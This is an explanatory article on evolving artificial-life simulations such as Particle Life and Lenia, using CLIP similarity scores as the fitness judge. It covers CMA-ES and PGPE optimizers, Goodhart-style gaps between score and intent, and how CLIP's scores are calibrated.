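# Vision-Language Models as Fitness Judges for Evolving Simulations, and How the Score Departs from the Intent

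## Vision-language models as judges of simulations: the basic ideas

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together. Given a picture and a phrase, it can produce a number for how well they match. The model can therefore act as the judge in a search, where a program tries many settings of a simulation, renders each result as a picture, and moves towards the settings whose pictures score best.

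*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) ran such a search for "a caterpillar". Its simulation, Particle Life, scatters 5,000 particles of six types over a plane and lets them push and pull on one another. A six-by-six table sets how strongly each type attracts or repels each other type. The table need not be symmetric, so yellow particles can be drawn towards green ones while the green ones are pushed away from them. Six more numbers set how close particles may come, so 42 numbers describe the simulated world. Nobody can tell from those numbers what will have formed after 1,000 steps, so the program runs the simulation, scores a picture of the final state against the words "a caterpillar", and adjusts the numbers. It does this for 10,000 rounds of 16 candidates each.

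After their search produced a caterpillar, Kumar and colleagues tested what it depended on. It appeared only when the simulation had at least 1,000 particles, and the strength of the interaction between green and yellow particles mattered more than any other setting. They measured both effects with the same score that the search had maximized, so strictly speaking, the results show only what affects the score.

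The usual alternatives to such a judge are formulas and people. Artificial life, the field that studies life by building simulations of it, has long used automatic search for targets that a researcher could write down, such as the speed of a moving pattern or the number of simulated organisms still alive at the end. "Lifelike" and "interesting" are hard to define this way. One candidate measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. No general procedure can compute it, and random static scores near the top even though nobody would call static lifelike. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such measures almost always miss part of the human notion they are meant to capture.

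People have the notion but tire of judging. In interactive evolutionary computation, a person rates or picks the candidates in each generation, and Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, call user fatigue the biggest technological hurdle the method faces. A classical session shows about 20 candidates in each of about 20 generations, or about 400 pictures, while the caterpillar search scored 160,000.

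Automatic judges replaced people in evolving pictures before anyone applied them to simulations. On the website Picbreeder, visitors picked the images they liked, and those became the parents of the next generation. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) replaced the visitors with image classifiers, and evolution produced many images that the classifiers labelled with near certainty but people could not recognize. A classifier covers only a fixed list of categories. *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (Fernando, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) instead evolved drawings to match free text, using a model with one encoder for images and another for text. *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) did the same with arrangements of triangles. Kumar and colleagues extended the idea to simulations in December 2024.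 In 2025, *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* described a swarm simulation steered by text prompts, and *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues) added a second model that proposes new targets during the search.

### The simulation, and why gradients may not help

A substrate is a family of simulations that share a design and differ in their parameters. Particle Life is one substrate; each choice of the 42 numbers picks out one simulation in it. Kumar and colleagues split a simulation into three parts. There is an initial state *s*₀, often random. A step rule turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. A renderer turns a state into an image. Writing θ for the parameters, the picture that reaches the judge after *T* steps is

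picture(θ) = Render(Step(Step(… Step(*s*₀) …))), with Step applied *T* times.

The parameters usually control the step rule, but they can also control the initial state or the renderer. Some substrates need a searchable renderer because people can't interpret their raw state by looking at it.

The standard way to tune many parameters is to follow the gradient, which gives how fast the score would rise or fall as each parameter changes. Some simulations have no gradient to follow. Conway's Game of Life, for example, belongs to a substrate in which each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Each rule therefore has 18 yes-or-no entries, which gives 262,144 possible rules with no intermediate rules between them. A renderer can cause the same problem if it paints a pixel black whenever a particle covers the pixel's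 centre, because a tiny movement of the particle either changes nothing or changes the pixel's colour all at once.

A gradient can also be mathematically correct but useless. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace this to chaos. By the chain rule, the gradient through *T* steps contains products of up to *T* matrices, each recording how a small change in the state at one step alters the state at the next. If a typical step enlarges small differences by ten per cent, 1,000 steps multiply them by about 10⁴¹; if it shrinks them by ten per cent, they nearly vanish. In their tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the objective looked smooth over a few steps but jagged over many. Averaging over random seeds smoothed it again, but the variance of the gradient estimates still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

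Newer measurements fit this picture, with qualifications. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of masses bouncing between two walls, from launches that differed by about one part in a million. The spread of the resulting gradients grew roughly seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With only one wall, the chain bounced once and left, and the spread stayed flat. They also scored launches by the energy of contact with the wall. When the chain moved too slowly to reach it, the gradient was exactly zero, so an optimizer could not learn from it that a fast enough launch would change the score. Shu and colleagues do not claim that their chain is chaotic, and they stress that gradients often work well on smooth, short problems. Kumar and colleagues also used gradients, for neural cellular automata, whose step rule is a neural network, but propagated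 them through only 16 steps at a time.

Black-box search can still be used where gradients fail. It needs only the score of each candidate, so, as Tian and Ha point out, neither the renderer nor the computation of the score has to be differentiable. The caterpillar search used an evolution strategy, a black-box method that samples candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards those that scored best. Because the method never multiplies the step matrices together, chaos cannot blow up its estimates in the same way, and the estimates stay bounded as long as the score is bounded.

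Despite that robustness, black-box estimates get worse as the number of parameters grows, as Metz and colleagues note. Forty-two parameters is a comfortable number, but the version of Lenia that Kumar and colleagues searched, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, has 45 parameters for its dynamics and 3,072 for its initial state. Dropping the gradient also doesn't make the substrate's behavior change more smoothly with its parameters. When Kumar and colleagues blended the parameters of two simulations of flocking birds, the intermediate flocks looked disordered and resembled neither parent.

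### From captions to a score

The judge in the caterpillar search was CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the input. Both encoders' embeddings are in the same space, so an image embedding can be compared with a text embedding.

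CLIP learns to compare images with text through contrastive training. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the procedure computes the similarity of every image with every caption. This gives a square table of about a billion entries, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The procedure treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which caption came with that image. A learned factor scales the similarities, a softmax turns them into probabilities, and the loss is high when the true caption gets a low probability. The procedure does the same for each column, where the question is which image came with that caption. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the average of the two losses, which moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of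 mismatched pairs apart.

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to pictures. This task is relative, because CLIP only had to rank the right caption above the other captions in the batch. It was not trained to judge how good an example of a caterpillar a picture was.

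The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors **a** and **b**,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The dot product **a** · **b** multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The length |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose embeddings had three dimensions instead of CLIP's hundreds, and the text "a caterpillar" had the embedding (2, 1, 2). Its length would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Three candidate pictures, whose embeddings also have length 3, would score as follows.

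| Picture | Embedding | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| B | (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| C | (2, −2, −1) | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The search would favour A. The score depends only on an embedding's direction, so an embedding of (10, 20, 20) would also score 0.89. (CLIP's real scores are much lower even for good matches, partly because its image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.) The caterpillar search looks for the θ that maximizes cos(image embedding of picture(θ), text embedding of "a caterpillar").

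A generative judge, by contrast, is a vision-language model that answers questions in words. The experimenter can ask it to rate a picture from one to ten, choose the better of two, or accept or reject one. It can also give a reason, although the reason may not reflect how it reached the answer. A similarity score comes with no reason. Fernando and colleagues noted that their own critic rewarded one way of depicting a phrase over another without explanation. But similarity scores are more fine-grained. Two nearly identical pictures usually get slightly different cosines, which an evolution strategy can use, while a generative judge may give both a six. The two kinds of model can also be used together. Baid and colleagues had the generative model Gemma-3 write the next target based on a simulation's visual history, and the search then tried to match it.

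### The score and the intent

The intended concept is what the person who wrote the prompt wants the simulation to produce. The similarity score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the search optimizes in its place. Goodhart's law concerns the gap between the two. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in the 1970s that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states the law in a form that fits a search well. Every state *s* of a system has a true value *G*(*s*), which the person choosing among states cannot observe, and a proxy value *M*(*s*), which they can. They keep the states with high *M* in the hope that *G* is also high.

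In the mildest case, *M* is *G* plus random noise. The candidate with the highest *M* then tends to have lucky noise as well as a high *G*. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate that scores four units above average has an expected true value only two units above average. The winner is therefore likely to be worse than its score, but on average it is still better than a candidate chosen at random, and a higher score means a higher expected true value.

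In Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case, which is more dangerous for evolved pictures, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between *M* and *G* no longer holds. CLIP learned its similarities from images that people had put on the internet with text beside them, and an optimizer can produce images unlike those. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that weak optimization may show no sign of the breakdown, so a short trial run that looks fine is poor evidence about a long one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) ties the amount of damage to how the discrepancy between proxy and goal depends on the goal, and to how often the proxy takes extreme values.

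In a search with a text prompt, the score can depart from the intent in two places. The first is between the picture and the prompt, when the judge gives a high score to a picture in which people see no caterpillar. When Fernando and colleagues let evolution set individual pixels, the images scored highly but looked nothing like the text to a human observer. Randomly changing the perspective before each scoring limited the problem, and drawing with strokes or shapes gave evolution less freedom to exploit.

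The score can also depart from the intent when the judge correctly matches the picture to the prompt, but the prompt leaves out part of what the person wanted. Sakana AI, the company behind much of the caterpillar work, lists "cell division" among the prompts for Particle Life and "a self-replicating pattern" among those for Lenia. Both phrases describe something that happens over time, but a single-prompt search scores only one picture of the final state. Two round clusters side by side could earn a high score for "cell division" even if they had formed separately. A researcher who wanted a caterpillar that crawls would have the same problem, because the prompt doesn't mention crawling.

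To tell the cases apart, a researcher can show the picture and the prompt to someone who knows nothing about the project. If that person sees no match, the judge scored the picture wrongly. If they agree with the judge and the researcher is still unhappy, the prompt doesn't describe what the researcher wanted, and a more accurate judge would still give the picture a high score.

A search can also end with a low score. Kumar and colleagues attribute many of their failed searches to the substrate, which could not form the requested shape with any parameter settings. This kind of failure is at least visible in the score.

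## Setting up the search

To set up a search like the one for the caterpillar, a researcher chooses a substrate, a way of drawing it, a prompt, an encoder and an optimizer. A program then repeats a short loop thousands of times. The loop is easy to write, and the earlier choices require most of the judgement.

The substrate limits which pictures the search can reach. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most expressive substrate would have a parameter for every colour value of every pixel in a video. A search over it could reach any picture but would not show how complex forms emerge from simple rules. They favour substrates that have very little information built in but can still produce a great deal. Searching over free pixels also risks the failure that Fernando and colleagues encountered, where evolved images scored well but looked nothing like the text. A substrate that is too rigid,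 however, may be unable to produce the requested form.

The researcher also picks which numbers the search may change. In Particle Life, Kumar and colleagues searched the interaction table and the repulsion distances, and left the starting positions random. In Boids, a model of flocking, 128 simulated birds steer with the same neural network. The network takes in the positions and velocities of 16 nearby birds and outputs how sharply to turn. The search changes the network's weights. In Lenia, the search sets the starting pattern as well as the rule.

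The researcher then renders the simulation as images. In the README that Kumar published with the code, CLIP receives frames of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 512 numbers for each. The researcher chooses the colours, background and particle size, and these choices can affect the score.

The search needs a time to apply the prompt as well as a wording, because the pattern may not have formed yet if the prompt comes too early. Kumar and colleagues apply a single prompt to the final state, after 256 steps in Lenia and 1,000 in Boids and Particle Life. For neural cellular automata, they also used a sequence of prompts, each applied at a different time. In a Lenia simulation, they found that the CLIP embedding's rate of change levels off just when the simulation starts to look static. They suggest using this to decide when to stop a simulation, and it could also help decide when to apply the prompt.

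The encoder has to embed both images and text prompts. This rules out DINOv2, which Kumar and colleagues used in other experiments, because it has no text encoder. The choice of optimizer depends mostly on the number of parameters and whether the simulation has usable gradients.

### The objective and the loop

Kumar and colleagues call their method ASAL, for Automated Search for Artificial Life. Its objective for text prompts is

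θ\* = arg max over θ of E_T [ ⟨ VLM_img(RS^T(θ)), VLM_txt(prompt_T) ⟩ ].

- θ is the list of parameters, and θ\* is the setting that the search is looking for.
- RS^T(θ) is the picture of the simulation after *T* steps. "RS" stands for render and simulate.
- VLM_img and VLM_txt are the image encoder and the text encoder.
- prompt_T is the text that the researcher has attached to time *T*.
- The angle brackets are an inner product, which equals the cosine when both embeddings have length 1.
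- E_T is an average over all the times that have a prompt.

With one prompt at one time there is nothing to average, and the objective is just the similarity score of the final picture.

The formula averages over times but not over starting states. The starting state *s*₀ can be random, so the same θ can produce different pictures on different runs. Kumar and colleagues evaluated each candidate from a single random seed, so the search rewards a setting for what it does from one start. Checking whether it does the same from other starts requires a separate test. Averaging over eight starts would make the score more reliable, but the search would take eight times as much computation.

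Before the loop begins, the program embeds the prompt once. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch of candidate settings from the optimizer's current probability distribution.
2. Simulate each candidate for *T* steps.
3. Render each final state.
4. Embed each picture with the image encoder.
5. Score each picture by its cosine with the text embedding.
6. Update the distribution, using the candidates and their scores.

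Baid and colleagues, who built on ASAL, call the optimizer only in the first and last steps of their pseudocode, using "ask" and "tell". The steps in between can therefore be changed without modifying the optimizer. Their program also records the best setting so far, which is sensible because the distribution may later drift away from it.

### CMA-ES and its diagonal version

ASAL's single-prompt searches use a variant of CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) calls CMA-ES the most popular and most efficient evolution strategy. It draws points from a normal distribution described by three quantities. The mean *m* is the current best guess at the parameters. The step size σ sets how widely the points spread overall. The covariance matrix *C* sets the shape of the spread, meaning how far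 it stretches along each parameter and which parameters tend to change together.

Each iteration begins by drawing λ candidates,

θ_k = *m* + σ *y*_k, with *y*_k drawn from N(0, *C*).

After scoring, the algorithm sorts the candidates and usually keeps the better half. It uses only their order. This suits CLIP, whose scores for good and bad matches may differ by a few hundredths. If the other candidates score 0.26, one that scores 0.27 ranks first, just as it would with a score of 0.9.

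**The mean.** The new mean is a weighted average of the surviving candidates, with the largest weight on the best:

*m* ← *m* + σ Σ *w*_i *y*_i.

**The step size.** The algorithm adjusts the step size σ using the evolution path, a running sum of the mean's movements in which older movements gradually fade. If the mean has moved in much the same direction for several iterations, the path is longer than random movements would make it. Larger steps would have covered the same distance faster, so σ grows. If the movements have mostly cancelled out, the mean is probably moving around one spot, and σ shrinks. A damping constant keeps σ from changing too abruptly. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) gives two reasons for adapting σ separately, even though adapting *C* also changes the size of the cloud. Updating *C* can enlarge the cloud in only one direction for each selected step, and the fastest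 learning rate that is safe for *C* is too slow for the overall scale.

**The covariance matrix.** *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) gives the update as

*C* ← (1 − *c*₁ − *c*_μ) *C* + *c*₁ *p* *p*ᵀ + *c*_μ Σ *w*_i *y*_i *y*_iᵀ.

The first term keeps most of the old matrix. The last term stretches the cloud along the steps that led to this iteration's best candidates. Because *y* *y*ᵀ is the same for a step and its opposite, steady progress along a line and jumping back and forth on it affect the last term in the same way. The middle term distinguishes the two by using a second evolution path, *p*, to stretch the cloud along the direction in which the mean has been travelling.

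*Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) notes that the updates of the mean and of the last term amount to maximum-likelihood estimation. Roughly, they change the distribution so that it would have been more likely to produce the candidates that did well.

Suppose an update with two parameters starts from a mean of (0, 0), σ = 1, and a *C* with a variance of 1 for each parameter and no correlation. The two best candidates took the steps (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). With equal weights, the mean moves to (1.5, 0.75). The squared steps average (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 for the first parameter and (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for the second. If we leave out the path term and use a learning rate of 0.2, the variances become 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.925. The product of the two coordinates averages (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so the covariance rises from 0 to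 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. In the next iteration, candidates with a high first parameter will tend to have a high second one too.

*A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity* (Ros and Hansen, 2008) introduced sep-CMA-ES, which leaves out the covariances between parameters. It keeps only the diagonal of *C*, which holds one variance for each parameter, and samples each parameter independently. In the example, it would compute the variances, 1.3 and 0.925, but not the covariance, 0.25. The mean and the step size work as before.

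A modern computer can easily store the full matrix for Lenia's 3,117 parameters. The matrix has *n*² entries for *n* parameters, or about 9.7 million here, while the diagonal version has only 3,117 variances. The diagonal version is usually preferred because it uses fewer computing resources, but *LM-CMA* (2015) puts the point where storage becomes prohibitive at above 10,000 parameters.

At Lenia's size, the slow learning of the full matrix is a bigger problem. The formulas for the learning rates *c*₁ and *c*_μ in *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* have roughly *n*² in the denominator, because a matrix with more entries takes more evidence to estimate. With 16 candidates, the customary weights and 3,117 parameters, the two rates add up to less than one millionth. After 10,000 iterations, the search would have replaced less than one per cent of the starting matrix, and the cloud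 would have kept practically its original shape. The diagonal version has far fewer entries to estimate, so Ros and Hansen could raise the learning rate. Implementations commonly multiply it by about *n*/3, here a factor of about 1,000, and the variances can then adapt fully within a few thousand iterations.

The diagonal version cannot learn that two parameters should change together. That matters less than one might expect in large problems. In tests in the conference paper of the same title, Sep-CMA-ES needed fewer evaluations than full CMA-ES above about 100 parameters, even on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test case whose curved valley makes the parameters depend on one another. Particle Life, however, has only 42 parameters, so the full matrix would learn at about 0.4 per cent per iteration, which is fast enough for a run of 10,000 iterations. Kumar and colleagues used the diagonal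 version there too, but a full matrix could have learned, for example, that the attraction of yellow to green and the repulsion of green from yellow work best in a fixed proportion.

### PGPE, and when to use gradients

PGPE, short for policy gradients with parameter-based exploration, is another black-box method whose cost grows only linearly with the number of parameters. It also samples around a mean, but uses the scores to estimate a gradient. In a common form, it draws a random change ε, tries both *m* + ε and *m* − ε, and computes

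gradient estimate = average of ε × [score(*m* + ε) − score(*m* − ε)] / (2σ²).

If the score is higher on the plus side, the estimate points that way. Suppose there is one parameter, σ and ε are both 0.1, and the two scores are 0.26 and 0.24. The estimate is then 0.1 × (0.26 − 0.24) / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.1, which is the rise in score divided by the distance between the two trials. An ordinary gradient optimizer, such as Adam or ClipUp (which was designed for PGPE), then uses this estimate in place of a gradient computed through the simulation.

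Tian and Ha used PGPE with ClipUp for their 2021 triangle drawings. Each triangle has ten parameters: six for its corners, three for its colour and one for its opacity. Fifty triangles have 500. They compared PGPE with a simpler evolutionary method, which mutates the drawing and uses simulated annealing to decide whether to keep each change. In this test the target was the *Mona Lisa*, and the score measured how closely the pixels matched, without using a language model. After 10,000 iterations PGPE reached 99.62 per cent and the simpler method 97.23 per cent. The simpler method had still not caught up after 56 times as many iterations.

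Tian and Ha say that CMA-ES usually performs better than PGPE, but that its quadratic complexity limits it to smaller problems. Two years later, Tian (2023), in *Evolving Three Dimension (3D) Abstract Art*, switched to CMA-ES to place triangles in space, with 13 numbers per triangle. He found that it performed better and added only marginally to the running time. The increase may have been small partly because his program ray-traced every scene, which is slow, and an optimizer's computing time matters only relative to the simulation's.

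True gradients are the better choice when everything between the parameters and the score is differentiable, the gradient passes through few steps, and there are many parameters. One backward pass then gives the slope for every parameter, whereas a black-box method has to estimate it from a handful of noisy trials. CLIP's image encoder is differentiable, so only the simulation or the renderer can block the gradient. Neural cellular automata meet all three conditions if training splits the simulation into short segments, as Kumar and colleagues did. They kept a pool of 256 simulation states and repeatedly took eight of them, ran them for one segment and followed the gradient, over a million iterations.

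The choice of optimizer can also affect the style of the result. Tian and Ha fitted 200 triangles to text prompts, once with PGPE and once with gradients through a differentiable renderer. They judged that both sets of drawings matched the text, but that the evolved ones had clearer shapes and boundaries. They describe their gradient version as only "reasonably working", so the comparison doesn't show that evolution beats a well-tuned gradient method. Some substrates need no optimizer. Kumar and colleagues searched the 262,144 relatives of the Game of Life for lasting novelty by running every one.

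### One run in Lenia

Lenia (Chan, 2018) is a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which a cell can have any value between 0 and 1. At each step, the program takes a weighted average of the values around a cell and feeds it into a growth function, which raises the cell's value a little if the average is middling and lowers it if the average is very low or very high. Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" of moving, self-maintaining patterns in 18 families. Many of these species came from interactive evolution, in which a person selected which patterns to evolve further.

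In ASAL's version, the 3,072 parameters for the starting pattern describe a grid of 32 by 32 cells with three values each, and the other 45 set the rule. Kumar and colleagues centred the search on a solution that Chan had published in 2020. To keep the simulation stable, they also passed the rule parameters through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each one between a lower and an upper limit.

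For each prompt, Sep-CMA-ES had the same budget as in the caterpillar search, 10,000 iterations of 16 candidates, with a mutation rate of 0.1. At 256 steps per simulation, that makes about 41 million steps of Lenia, all from one random seed. The budget allows only about 51 simulations per parameter, compared with about 3,800 in Particle Life. The population is also small for the problem. The documentation of a Java mathematics library, Hipparchus' *Class CMAESOptimizer.PopulationSize*, recommends about 4 + 3 ln(*n*) candidates when there is no better guide. For Particle Life's 42 parameters this gives 15, close to the 16 that Kumar and colleagues used, but for Lenia it gives 28. A larger population searches more widely but takes longer per iteration.

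Starting near a known pattern probably helped a good deal. With most settings, patterns in a system like Lenia either die out or fill the screen, and CLIP's scores would differ little among 16 blank pictures. But a search with so few trials per parameter may never get far from where it started, so a prompt's failure could be due to the starting point, Lenia itself, or both.

### What the searches found, and why some failed

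Sakana AI's published results include a Lenia simulation for the prompt "a self-replicating pattern", flocks for "collective intelligence" and "a Fibonacci spiral in nature", and a Particle Life world for "a diverse ecosystem of cells". Kumar and colleagues judged these by eye and write that the optimization works well "from a qualitative perspective". They report no success rate and no ratings by people who had not seen the prompts. They plot the score over each run, but this curve can only show that the optimizer improved its own objective.

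Judging by eye also works better when the prompt describes something with a recognizable look. Most people could tell whether a flock has formed a spiral, but "collective intelligence" has no particular look, so almost any coordinated flock could pass. A concrete noun is therefore more informative for a first test of a new substrate.

Kumar and colleagues think most failures come from a substrate's limited expressivity, meaning the range of forms it can produce. The clearest support for this view is that the caterpillar needed at least 1,000 particles. With fewer, the simulation may have lacked the material for a segmented body, however well the optimizer worked.

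But a poor match can also mean that the search stopped too soon or got stuck, even though the substrate could have formed the shape. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can take a simulation with known parameters, use the embedding of its picture as the target instead of the text, and start the search from different parameters. The substrate can produce that picture, so if the search still fails to get close, the problem is the optimizer or its budget. If the search succeeds there but fails on the prompt, the substrate's limited expressivity becomes the more likely explanation. Kumar and colleagues report no such control, so their diagnosis is plausible but untested for most prompts.

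Changing the substrate to fix one problem can make it less expressive. Patterns in Lenia sometimes vanish mid-simulation. The variant Flow-Lenia prevents this by conserving total mass, but it produced nothing interesting in preliminary experiments by Baid and colleagues. More freedom doesn't always help either. Tian and Ha drew the same prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 200 triangles. With 200, the drawing of Google's headquarters improved, but "a picture of Tokyo" came out badly. They suspect too many triangles covered one another.

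### Safeguards in the rendering

Tian and Ha found that their drawings worked reasonably well only after some changes to how they rendered and scored them.

They cropped each drawing at random several times, scored every crop, and averaged the scores. If a drawing's score depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, shifting the crop will lower the score considerably, but a recognizable castle will still look like a castle. They say this prevents overfitting and makes the optimization more stable.

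They also drew the triangles on a background of random noise. On a plain white canvas, the search could use the white as part of the picture, for example as sky or snow. Uncovered noise can't reliably serve this purpose, so the triangles have to form the picture.

Finally, they capped each triangle's opacity at 0.1 so that triangles in front could not hide those behind. They mainly wanted to keep all the triangles useful, but the cap also stops the search from producing a strong shape with a single triangle. Ten overlapping triangles at the maximum opacity still let about 35 per cent of the background through (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

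With these safeguards and 50 triangles, 2,000 iterations were enough for text prompts, and four runs on the same prompt gave four clearly different drawings. Tian and Ha did not report results with each safeguard removed, so the relative importance of the safeguards is unknown.

ASAL seems not to have used random crops, noise backgrounds or a cap on opacity, since neither the paper nor Kumar's README mentions them. The example in the README renders the simulation at 224 by 224 pixels and embeds the frames directly. The opacity cap has no obvious counterpart in Lenia, which has no overlapping shapes, but crops and backgrounds would be easy to add to any of the substrates. Kumar and colleagues may have felt less need for these measures because a simulation restricts the picture much more than free triangles do. For example, 42 numbers cannot set the positions of 5,000 particles individually.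 They did not test how much protection this restriction gives.

Tian's 3D work used several camera views in a similar way to the crops. Typically, four cameras viewed the triangles from four sides and the score was the average across views, so an object had to match the prompt from every side. When he gave the cameras different prompts, the search found a single object that looked like "Walt Disney World" from two sides and "an annoyed cat" from the other two. This showed a limit of averaging, which constrains only the views it includes, so the object can look like anything from other angles.

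### A system with people in the loop

*Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* describes a 2025 system that applies the same loop to a swarm and lets people intervene. The search adjusts only a few parameters, including each agent's sensing range, top speed and motion noise, and how strongly it aligns with its neighbours, moves towards them or keeps its distance. With so few parameters, full CMA-ES is practical, and the system runs it with 16 candidates per generation. CLIP scores selected frames of each simulation against the prompt.

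The main addition is a small language model called Prompt2Param, which the team trained on 100 prompts paired with suitable swarm settings. Given a new prompt, such as "expand like a nebula", it proposes a starting point for the search and a direction that biases it throughout. Kumar and colleagues instead started their Lenia search from a known pattern. The system also adds random mutations and monitors how varied the pictures are, to keep the search from settling too early. Users can pick a favourite as the parent of the next generation or rewrite the prompt at any time.

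Ten people tried the system in a controlled study. For "jellyfish", "galaxy" and "eye", the prompt-guided search produced results with higher CLIP scores than tuning the settings by hand, and participants rated these results higher and preferred them. When participants revised their own prompts over three rounds, CLIP scores and satisfaction both rose. Participants also rated the prompt-based tool above manual tuning for creativity, control and ease of use.

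The CLIP scores in this study are weak evidence because one side of the comparison was maximizing them. A search that raises the CLIP score should outscore a person trying to make a nice jellyfish, even if its jellyfish is worse. The human ratings are better evidence because the search did not optimize them directly. But there were only ten participants, and people who have just typed "jellyfish" are primed to see one. The design also doesn't show what produced the advantage. Prompt2Param might have supplied a good jellyfish before evolution began, and a comparison with its first proposal alone would have shown how much the search with CLIP added.

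## What a text-image similarity score rewards

### Reading the numbers

A cosine can reach 1, but CLIP gives even good matches only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, scored ten famous paintings against captions naming their titles and painters. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own caption and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the others. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the same captions, so it often outscored paintings paired with the wrong caption. With the caption for Klimt's *The Kiss*, for example, the noise scored 0.15 and Picasso's *Guernica* scored 0.03.

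Ordinary photographs fall in the same range. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of 30.48 (the cosine multiplied by 100) for COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs. A simulation that scores 0.15 is therefore about where noise would be, not halfway to a match, and a rise from 0.15 to 0.27 covers most of the useful range.

The level of the score means so little because CLIP's training only compares captions with one another. It gives the true caption the probability

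*P* = exp(*a*_true / τ) / Σ exp(*a*_j / τ),

where the *a*_j are the cosines between one image and every caption in the batch, and τ is a learned temperature. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves *P* unchanged, so only differences count. CLIP's temperature settled at 0.01, which means that a lead of 0.05 over another caption makes the true one e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. Once the true caption has such a lead, the loss offers little reason to push its cosine towards 1.

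*Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that a raw similarity score is better for ranking than for measuring, and needs calibration against human judgments before its size can be interpreted. Comparing scores between prompts is also risky. The noise image scored 0.18 with the caption for the *Mona Lisa* and 0.12 with the one for *Las Meninas*. If a search reaches 0.27 for "a caterpillar" and 0.25 for "a spiral", the caterpillar isn't necessarily the better result. To get a scale for a new prompt, a researcher can score some noise, a few unoptimized simulations and a few real pictures of what the prompt describes.

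Scores don't carry over between encoders either. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) compares mirroring a picture with sliding it sideways so that the strip cut off at one edge reappears at the other. CLIP's scores changed more when the picture slid than when it was mirrored, but the scores of SigLIP, a CLIP-like model trained with a different loss, did not. This matters because many simulated worlds wrap around at the edges. Sliding such a world changes nothing in it, but a creature on the edge appears in two pieces, and CLIP may score it lower.

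### The modality gap

CLIP's low cosines also reflect the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 captioned photographs and found that the images and captions occupied completely separate regions. All the embeddings have length 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Embeddings within each region were close together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions.

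These figures give a rough estimate of what an arbitrary mismatch should score. Let **m** be the average image embedding and **n** the average text embedding. Then

|**m** − **n**|² = |**m**|² + |**n**|² − 2 **m** · **n**.

The left side is 0.82², or about 0.67. The squared length of an average embedding nearly equals the average cosine within its group, so the first two terms on the right are about 0.47 and 0.51. That leaves **m** · **n** ≈ 0.15, which is the average cosine between a randomly chosen image and a randomly chosen caption. Freiberger and colleagues used a different version of CLIP, but their noise image scored about the same.

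Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues found that it exists before training. An untrained network maps almost any input into a narrow cone (in one image network, two inputs had an average cosine of 0.99), and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Liang and colleagues also argued that training preserves the gap, because CLIP's loss rose when they moved the trained image and text embeddings towards each other.

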